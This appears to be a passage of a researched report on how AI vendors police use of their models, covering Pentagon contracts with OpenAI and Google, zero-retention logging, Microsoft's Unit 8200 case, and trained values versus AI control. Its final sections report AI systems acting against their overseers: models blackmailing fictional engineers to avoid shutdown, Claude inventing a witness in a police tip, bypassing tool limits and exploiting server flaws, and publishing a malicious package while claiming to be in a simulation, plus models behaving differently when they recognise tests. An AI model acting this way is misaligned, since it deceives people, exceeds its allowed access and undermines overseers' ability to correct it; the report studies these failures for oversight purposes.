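That depends on whether the staff have a right to see the file, and OpenAI has not described one. The engineers' stated job is to help the government use the system, not to audit it. Auditing would also take a great many engineers, since the Department has over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer who found a breach might be unable to describe it to managers who lack the right clearance,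 and could not tell the public.

The Department could make these checks more useful by attaching to each dataset a record of its source and legal authority, and letting OpenAI block any request without one. An analyst could still falsify a record, but an inspector could later find it, so this would be riskier than leaving a purpose unstated.

OpenAI knows where its models run and whether its classifiers are switched on, and the Department can't easily falsify this evidence. OpenAI has no such evidence for the records request, where the Department supplies the text and chooses what to leave out. "Independently verify" is therefore too strong for the surveillance red line. OpenAI is still better placed than Anthropic was, because a careless or very large breach might show up in its systems, and the company could block it.

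### Whether a cloud model can direct a weapon

For weapons, OpenAI relied mainly on where the model runs. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which this contract does not allow. This argument is reasonable for a weapon that carries the model on board. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher's view that current large language models are too big and too slow to embed in something like a drone.

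A model can choose a target without running on the weapon that hits it. A model in a data centre could pick out a vehicle from surveillance images and send its coordinates to a drone by radio. An enemy could jam the link, and the delay would rule out some uses, so a military has reasons to prefer software on board. These practical obstacles are smaller for a stationary target, such as a building. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

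Militaries already use large models in steps that lead up to the use of a weapon. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude, working through Palantir's Maven system, generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign. OpenAI's models are part of a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms and, according to Bloomberg Government, are meant to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. In the swarm project a person gives the commands, and someone still has to accept a proposed target.

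OpenAI would have trouble seeing whether that person remains. The model returns the same coordinates whether an officer studies them for an hour or a program passes them straight to a drone. Some cases fall in between. Laperruque describes Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target. One operator compared the human role to "a stamp of approval". In such a case, OpenAI's logs might show a human user but would provide little evidence of how much that user decided.

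Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out one kind of autonomous weapon, and only the contract restricts the others. The contract forbids using the model to direct such weapons independently only where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Amodei objected in his memo that Hegseth could change that policy on his own. If the contract's dated reference to the 2023 directive does lock in that version, any change he made would apply only to other suppliers' models.

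### When the safety stack blocks a lawful use

OpenAI's control over its safety stack may constrain the military more than Anthropic's two bans did. OpenAI can update its classifiers at any time, and a classifier can block a lawful request in the middle of an operation. Michael feared something similar when he wrote that a vendor might disable its model during a war. Tillipman notes the irony and asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that "all lawful purposes" allowed, a question the published clauses do not resolve.

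Hegseth's January strategy memo told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. On this account, OpenAI keeps its discretion over its safeguards as long as its models are sufficiently better than the alternatives.

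The threat to terminate is similarly weak, because OpenAI would use it only after a breach had happened. The Department would also have other suppliers, since the German broadcaster DW reported that it signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks in May. OpenAI would lose the revenue and could expect some of the treatment Anthropic got. Tillipman adds that termination might not work in wartime, citing a report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

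OpenAI's legal remedies depend on the type of contract it signed, which it did not specify when it announced the deal. The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards to AI companies as "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main federal procurement rules. The usual statute on contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. Documents released in September suggest that the classified deal amended OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which would make it an other transaction too.

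### Google's terms

Google's agreement, which *The Information* first reported in late April, allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a clause that gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the newspaper.

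According to Nolan, the agreement also mentions mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. It states that Google's technology "is not intended for" these uses and "should not be used for" them. Legal experts told her that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Like a warning label on a ladder, it advises against a use without committing the customer to avoid it.

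The larger difference is in who controls the safety settings. OpenAI says it has full discretion over them, whereas Google agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. So Google's contract, as reported, settles Tillipman's question in the government's favour.

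Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, however, and Bullock cautioned that other parts could undermine the assurances the company chose to show.

A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson described access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", as a responsible way to support national security. If Google hosts the models, it may be able to see some of what the Department does with them. But seeing a request is of limited use when Google has agreed to loosen the filter that would have blocked it. More than 600 employees had urged Google to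 refuse all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

### The documents released in September

On September 8, The Intercept published documents about the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which it had obtained through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Under all four agreements, the companies and the military exchange extensive information. The companies may receive briefings on missions and threats, and in return they advise on strategy and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that this last task is a conflict of interest.

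An amended OpenAI contract dated February 27 confirms that company engineers work inside the military. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run American operations in a particular region or field. This puts them closer to actual use than most outside auditors get, but they are also part of the effort they would have to report on.

The same document has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what OpenAI can inspect, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI. That may mean little, because the government had not yet produced their equivalent contracts for classified networks.

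The sharpest dispute is over how often OpenAI's model may refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version, P00003, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft by the Department, that OpenAI rejected the refusal clause, and that the signed contract does not contain the clause. The Department also says it released a draft by mistake.

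Biddle had reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew this confirmation and said the Department needed more time to look into it. A filing error could explain all of this, and so could a clause that OpenAI now regrets. The signed text would show which explanation is right, but neither party has released it.

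Even by OpenAI's account, the Department tried in early 2026 to get a model that would seldom refuse, which casts some doubt on how willingly it accepted OpenAI's "full discretion" over the safety stack a few weeks later. That discretion is also compatible with a low refusal rate. OpenAI could train a compliant model, leave its classifiers running and truthfully say that it controlled the safety stack.

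Because the contracts are secret, outsiders don't know whether the Department can override OpenAI's classifiers, how the parties define surveillance, or whether the frozen-law reading and the exclusion of the NSA are in the binding text. They also don't know what notice OpenAI must give before it terminates, who reads the classifiers' alerts on a classified network, or whether a classifier has ever blocked a military request. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's architecture might let Altman answer a similar question about OpenAI's models, but the government redacted the section of the contract most likely to show whether he could.

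## Usage policies, privacy promises and abuse monitoring for commercial customers

A customer can stop an AI vendor from looking at its use of a model by getting a promise of privacy in its contract, even without a classified network. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model will want the vendor to keep no copies and let no employee read them, and privacy rules may prevent it from buying the service without those terms. In the same contract, the hospital agrees to a usage policy that bans, for instance, breaking into other people's computers. The vendor's promise not to look makes it harder to check whether the hospital follows that policy.

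The customer is also a relying party here, since it can't check from outside whether the vendor deleted its data. Deletion still protects the customer better than a promise not to read the data, because nobody can steal or subpoena a record that no longer exists.

### What the vendors keep

Vendors commonly keep about a month of logs. OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier results from its business interface for up to 30 days so that it can enforce its policies. Customers it approves can choose zero data retention, which leaves their content out of those logs. OpenAI then makes them responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. If a software company builds a public chatbot on these terms, OpenAI gives up most of its own evidence about the chatbot's users and relies on the company to supervise them.

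Classifiers still check each request as it passes through. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report, and some features, such as file uploads, store data regardless. But the record that would let anyone compare today's request with last week's is gone. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of why this matters, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026): somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from a technician doing ordinary work, but the two together are more suspicious.

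Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026 for this reason. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers those models. No employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, enforced the rule by blocking requests to Claude Fable 5 unless the customer had switched on data sharing with Anthropic.

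In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would endanger the company's success, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it announced a new scanning method that would let it keep offering zero retention. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar method and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the method was ready. Anthropic attributed the change to its work with more than 100 customers, many of whom found it difficult to use a model that came with data retention. Those customers could also turn to a competitor, which probably strengthened their case.

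The temporary arrangement now also covers Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies only to a customer's internal business applications, though it may be extended to some products built on Claude. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

OpenAI has kept a similar right to start retaining a zero-retention customer's flagged content and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it has to notify the customer in writing first. This is fine when the culprit is one of the customer's users or someone with a stolen password, but a customer that is itself the culprit can use the warning to move its activity elsewhere before the logging starts.

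Google's terms depend partly on the customer's contract. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google uses classifiers to look for abuse of most of its own models. If they find something suspicious, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days and have authorised employees assess them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. Google treats some other companies' models more strictly. When a customer uses Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra through Google's cloud, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the model's maker approves an exemption. So Google may scrutinise a customer more closely for summarising a document with Claude Fable than with one of its own models, although the possible misuse is much the same.

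### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military shows how the two promises can conflict, although most of it concerned ordinary cloud storage. On August 6, 2025, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) described a system that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The system collected and stored recordings of millions of mobile phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. The unit had a customised and segregated area of Azure, which its commander had discussed with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021.

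TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store "a million calls an hour"* (2025) reports that the call-storage system had been running since 2022 and had supported targeting, detentions and lethal strikes. The article came from a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Microsoft denied knowing about the call data, but the reporters had internal documents and sources that suggested close collaboration.

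Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. Three months earlier, in May, Microsoft (2025) had reported finding no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, after interviewing dozens of employees, assessing documents and hiring an outside firm. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied. Those limits don't explain why the review missed this use, because the recordings were reportedly in one of Microsoft's own data centres in the Netherlands.

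The main limit on Microsoft's investigation came from its own privacy commitments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on September 25 that the company does not open customers' content "in this type of investigation". Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the second review instead used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The law firm Covington & Burling conducted the review with technical help from a consulting firm. The review found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

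Much of that evidence presumably existed in May. A large storage bill looks the same whether the customer is keeping phone calls or satellite images, so an investigator with only the bill would have little reason to suspect anything. By August the reviewers had an allegation about a particular unit, kind of data and country, and could check whether the bills and emails fitted it. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments, which did not bind the reporters.

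Headquarters may also have known less than its own local staff. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich was leaving as head of Microsoft Israel. His departure followed a company investigation into a claim that local management was not fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several governance managers had left too. Microsoft declined to respond to the report. If the report is accurate, the privacy promise was only part of the problem, and Microsoft could have learned a good deal from its local staff without opening customer files.

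Microsoft had complete operational control over the subscriptions, and on September 25 it used that control to disable specified cloud storage and AI services for one unit. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had a chance to show that its use had been within the terms.

Microsoft took seven weeks to investigate and act, and by then the recordings had probably been moved. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The cut-off ended Microsoft's involvement, but there is no sign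 that it stopped the surveillance.

The penalty was also not very heavy for a customer with other suppliers. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Those two companies hold the main Israeli government cloud contract, and Globes reports that their agreements are believed to make it difficult for them to cancel on their own. In terms of the deterrence condition, Unit 8200 kept the gain from about three years of use and lost roughly the cost of moving. Microsoft also lost business, although both sides reportedly wanted to renew the rest of the ministry's contract on a smaller scale.

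When it closed the case, Microsoft said it was tightening its reviews before signing national security contracts and examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. It said it would also review its policies periodically, give employees more guidance and let them report concerns anonymously through an internal portal. None of these measures lets Microsoft inspect what a customer stores. They should help it hear from people who already know about a breach, which is how it learned of this one, but an employee with a foreign security clearance may be forbidden to tell headquarters.

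As The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out, nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft therefore cut off a customer on circumstantial evidence. That was probably the right standard for a supplier deciding whether to keep a customer, but the public can't tell how much of the Guardian's account the records confirmed. EFF and four other groups had asked for the findings in a letter of May 7, 2026, but Microsoft's final summary devotes only a few paragraphs to the findings.

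### An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected

In the same month that Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, Anthropic found a serious breach of its own terms without help from reporters. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity, which it traced to a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, reports that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

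Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so the public doesn't know how long the group had been active before anyone noticed. The group had already broken into a small number of targets by the time Anthropic stopped it.

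Anthropic succeeded partly because the requests ran through its servers and it could analyse them together. The type of misuse also helped, since a model attacking a network has to receive instructions and results about that network, which leaves evidence of the breach in the requests. A stored recording of a phone call, however, doesn't show whether its owner had a legal basis for making it. Even with full access to Unit 8200's files, Microsoft would still have faced some of the questions about purpose and authority that OpenAI faces with the Pentagon.

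Anthropic might not have caught the campaign if it had checked each request and then discarded it. The company lists state-sponsored espionage among the patterns that appear only when classifiers can compare many requests. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was defending an unpopular retention rule. But OpenAI, which wanted to keep zero retention, accepts in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

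Banning accounts also does little to penalise a state, which can open new ones or switch to another model. Anthropic had good evidence from its logs, but outsiders had only its description of them and had to take most of the story on trust. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical details that defenders normally use to recognise an attacker in their own systems.

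### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to read or accounts to close, and users can remove the built-in refusals. The remaining restriction is the licence, whose terms users accept when they download the model.

Meta's licence for its Llama models included a usage policy that banned military and espionage applications. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had nonetheless used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Some of the researchers belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta responded that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its policy.

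Reuters learned of this from academic papers in which the researchers named the model they had used. If they hadn't named it, Meta might never have known. Once it knew, Meta could declare the licence void, but it couldn't recall the copy, and suing a Chinese military institute would have been pointless. There was no sign that the researchers had stopped using the model.

A licence has some force against a company with assets, lawyers and a reputation. Such a company may avoid a banned use because a court could award damages or a large customer might ask about it. The licence's value therefore depends heavily on who downloads the model, which the developer does not control. The developer can also change the terms. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work.

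### Scanning without reading

Some newer methods try to find misuse without letting employees browse customers' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes one that Anthropic built. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst might then learn that many people use Claude to debug web applications, without learning who they are.

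The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. That is a good result for a survey, but it is weaker evidence that Clio can find misuse, because a tool can get the overall mix right and still miss a handful of dangerous users. The rule that protects privacy by discarding small groups also discards rare behaviour, so Clio could miss a spy whose activity resembles no other customer's.

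Clio has helped detect misuse repeated across many accounts. It exposed a network of automated accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Acting on such findings requires knowing which accounts are involved, so Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace groups of conversations back to accounts. The privacy protection is therefore weaker when Anthropic enforces its rules than when it studies general use. Anthropic doesn't use Clio's results to ban anyone automatically.

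OpenAI's new method, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across a single customer's conversations. The customer stores the records on its own infrastructure, and automated systems search them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the records itself, encrypted with keys that the customer holds.

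Anthropic's equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also searches records in the customer's own cloud account, but Anthropic says the flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue trader, because the bank wants to catch the culprits as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse did involve stolen credentials. The arrangement would work poorly in a case like Unit 8200's, where the customer would have received an alert about its own policy. Anthropic says its other enforcement systems still apply to zero-retention traffic, so it would have kept some monitoring, but it would have lost the part it considers essential against the most sophisticated attacks.

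An alert that goes to the vendor is more useful against a dishonest customer. If Microsoft had received a signal in 2022 that one account held a huge archive of intercepted calls, it would have known what questions to ask three years before the Guardian's article. Unit 8200 might have refused any service that sent such signals, but Microsoft could have learned something from the refusal.

The vendor then has to decide how far to trust an alert when it can't read the conversations behind it. A hypothetical scan might catch 95 percent of the accounts misusing a model and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. If one account in 10,000 were misusing the model, then among a million accounts the scan would flag 95 of the 100 offenders and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. Reviewers normally sort these out by reading the conversations. Under Private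 Safety Processing, a customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant material with OpenAI. An innocent law firm would then have to show OpenAI a client's documents or risk losing access, and a guilty customer could choose what to show. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave detection or error rates when it announced its system, so it's hard to say how often this will happen.

Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, and at that moment whoever runs the computer could in principle copy the text. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A processor keeps the data in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and signs a statement of which program is running there. The customer can check the signature remotely before sending anything, and so would no longer have to rely only on the vendor's word that nobody is reading the conversation. Tetali argues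 in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy can.

Tetali, who works on this infrastructure at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Misuse changes, so a vendor will want to update its classifiers quickly, but the customer's assurance applies only to the version it has checked. If the customer must approve each version, it can delay the ones it dislikes, but without that requirement the vendor could send an update that copies more than it should. The signature proves only which program ran, and that program may be bad at recognising misuse.

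The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so this is a small worry for a bank that fears outside hackers but a larger one for a customer that mainly fears the data centre's owner. States that want to check each other's AI chips without revealing secrets would face the same weakness and much more determined attackers.

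## Trained values and monitoring in AI systems themselves

An AI system that ignores its instructions has no account, money or reputation to lose, unlike a customer that breaks a usage policy. People who give it work therefore have to rely on the values its developer trained into it, or on someone's ability to watch what it does and stop it.

### Values in writing

A model acquires its values in several stages of training. It first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, which means scoring the model's attempts at tasks and adjusting it towards the attempts that scored well. Several developers now publish a description of the conduct they want this training to produce.

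In *Claude's Constitution*, an Anthropic document of about 20,000 words, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude above all not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. They generally put this ahead of Claude's own ethical judgement because training is imperfect and a model might not detect its own bad values. They also want people to be able to trust Claude based on the evidence people have, even when Claude has better evidence that it is right. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the document in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

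OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI usually treats instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. It also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

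Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it appeared in September. Such rules are fairly easy to check, because an observer can often tell whether a model worked around a restriction. "Care" is much harder to check, but it applies in situations that no rule mentions.

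### What a contract has that training lacks

Contracts get much of their force from penalties and from courts that can impose them, and trained values have neither. A developer can retrain or retire a misbehaving model, but this deters only a model that wants to avoid it, and such a model might resist. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall earlier tests in which AI models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, so a threat that might deter a person instead prompted the misconduct.

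The deterrence condition applies to a party that weighs the likely gains and losses of breaking its word. If such a party has something to gain and nothing to lose (*L* = 0), it keeps its word only if someone is certain to catch and block every breach. Developers train values into a model so that it won't make this calculation, and a model that doesn't want to deceive anyone needs no penalty to deter it from deception.

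The arrangement is also odd because the developer writes the terms of the promise, but the model acts on them and the user relies on them. The developer can change the terms in the next version without asking the user.

A model can act against a trained value without deciding to, because it is in a situation unlike those in its training, whereas a customer who breaks a contract usually knows it. When Anthropic announced Claude's constitution, it acknowledged that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". The assurance the constitution provides depends on how often, and in which situations, they fail to do so.

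### Whether the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues measured this, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two older models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail tests. They varied the fine-tuning and counted how often the model misbehaved. Their main comparison averaged the results of three tests, each a fictional dilemma in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

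The obvious remedy, tried first, was to train Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. This helped surprisingly little. It worked far better when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faced the ethical problem, and the assistant gave careful advice.

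| Fine-tuning data | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Assistant behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

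The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted when they trained similar models further with reinforcement learning.

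These results are encouraging for reliance on trained values, because the training carried over to situations quite unlike it. But the first remedy, training directly on dilemmas like the test, lowered the score on the test without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that trains on its own test can therefore make a model look safer while leaving the test unable to detect the problem.

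Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model partly associated good behavior with the Claude character and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction when playing another character. This could matter in practice because businesses often give chatbots their own names, but the researchers tested only a fictional scenario.

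Kutasov and colleagues don't treat a score of zero as a guarantee, because their tests cover a limited set of failures, they worked mainly with smaller models, and they can't fully explain why some of the methods work. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues searched for methods that generalize and found a few, while Lindsey was describing what often happens.

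A developer can't tell from fine-tuning examples alone which values a model will apply elsewhere, because several different values could explain the same good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which values the documents had described. Testing helps only partly, since models may act differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic noted in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

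### Planning for bad values

Developers can also assume that training may have failed and use safeguards that should keep people safe even if the model's values are bad. Researchers call this approach AI control. The developer limits what the model can access, has people or other software check its work, and keeps the power to stop it. Banks do something similar when they require two employees to open a vault, however much they trust each one.

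This is narrower than control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, which includes training a model to refuse requests. A refusal depends on the model's dispositions, so it can't protect anyone if those dispositions are the problem.

AI control is attractive mainly because engineers can inspect it. They can check whether a computer has an internet connection much more easily than whether a model is honest. But restrictions make the model less useful. An assistant that can't open a web page can't book a flight, and one that waits for approval at every step saves its user little time.

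Checking also becomes harder when models produce more work than people can read. Developers then use other models to check the work, and have to trust those models' training. Askell and colleagues treat trained values and human oversight each as insurance against the other's failure. If Claude's ethics turn out badly, its acceptance of oversight should let people correct it. If that acceptance fails, they hope its decency will limit the damage.

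### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, in one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a web page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

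The model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, sign in to or register on a site, give out personal details or send anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so arguably the model broke none of them. But developers hope trained values will help in cases the rules don't mention, and honesty alone should have stopped the model from inventing a witness.

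The only safeguard known to have worked was on the police website, which marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the submission. They put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes this case and several others. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a website restricted to paying users or holders of an access token, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid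 exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. Microsoft's draft code forbids this, though it's unclear whether training on such a rule would have prevented it. Giving a model high scores for finishing tasks may encourage it to work around restrictions.

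Anthropic could in principle see these actions, because it ran the tests and had transcripts of them. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company found the problems during a review that began in July. Сизов takes this as a sign that Anthropic knew too little about what its models were doing in real time. That seems fair, since the transcripts let Anthropic reconstruct what had happened but couldn't help it stop a form from being sent if nobody read them until later.

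Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It is also changing its training, but its condition for restoring access is confirming that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is safer than relying on the new training, because Anthropic can test a monitor on known cases, and it is harder to show that a new disposition will hold. In the meantime, it will learn less about how its models behave on the real web, where its customers use them.

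Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than some it had reported earlier.

### When the test environment was real

In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that it uses with released models, which is normal for such tests.

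In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first accepted this as an honest mistake, but then re-ran parts of the session with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

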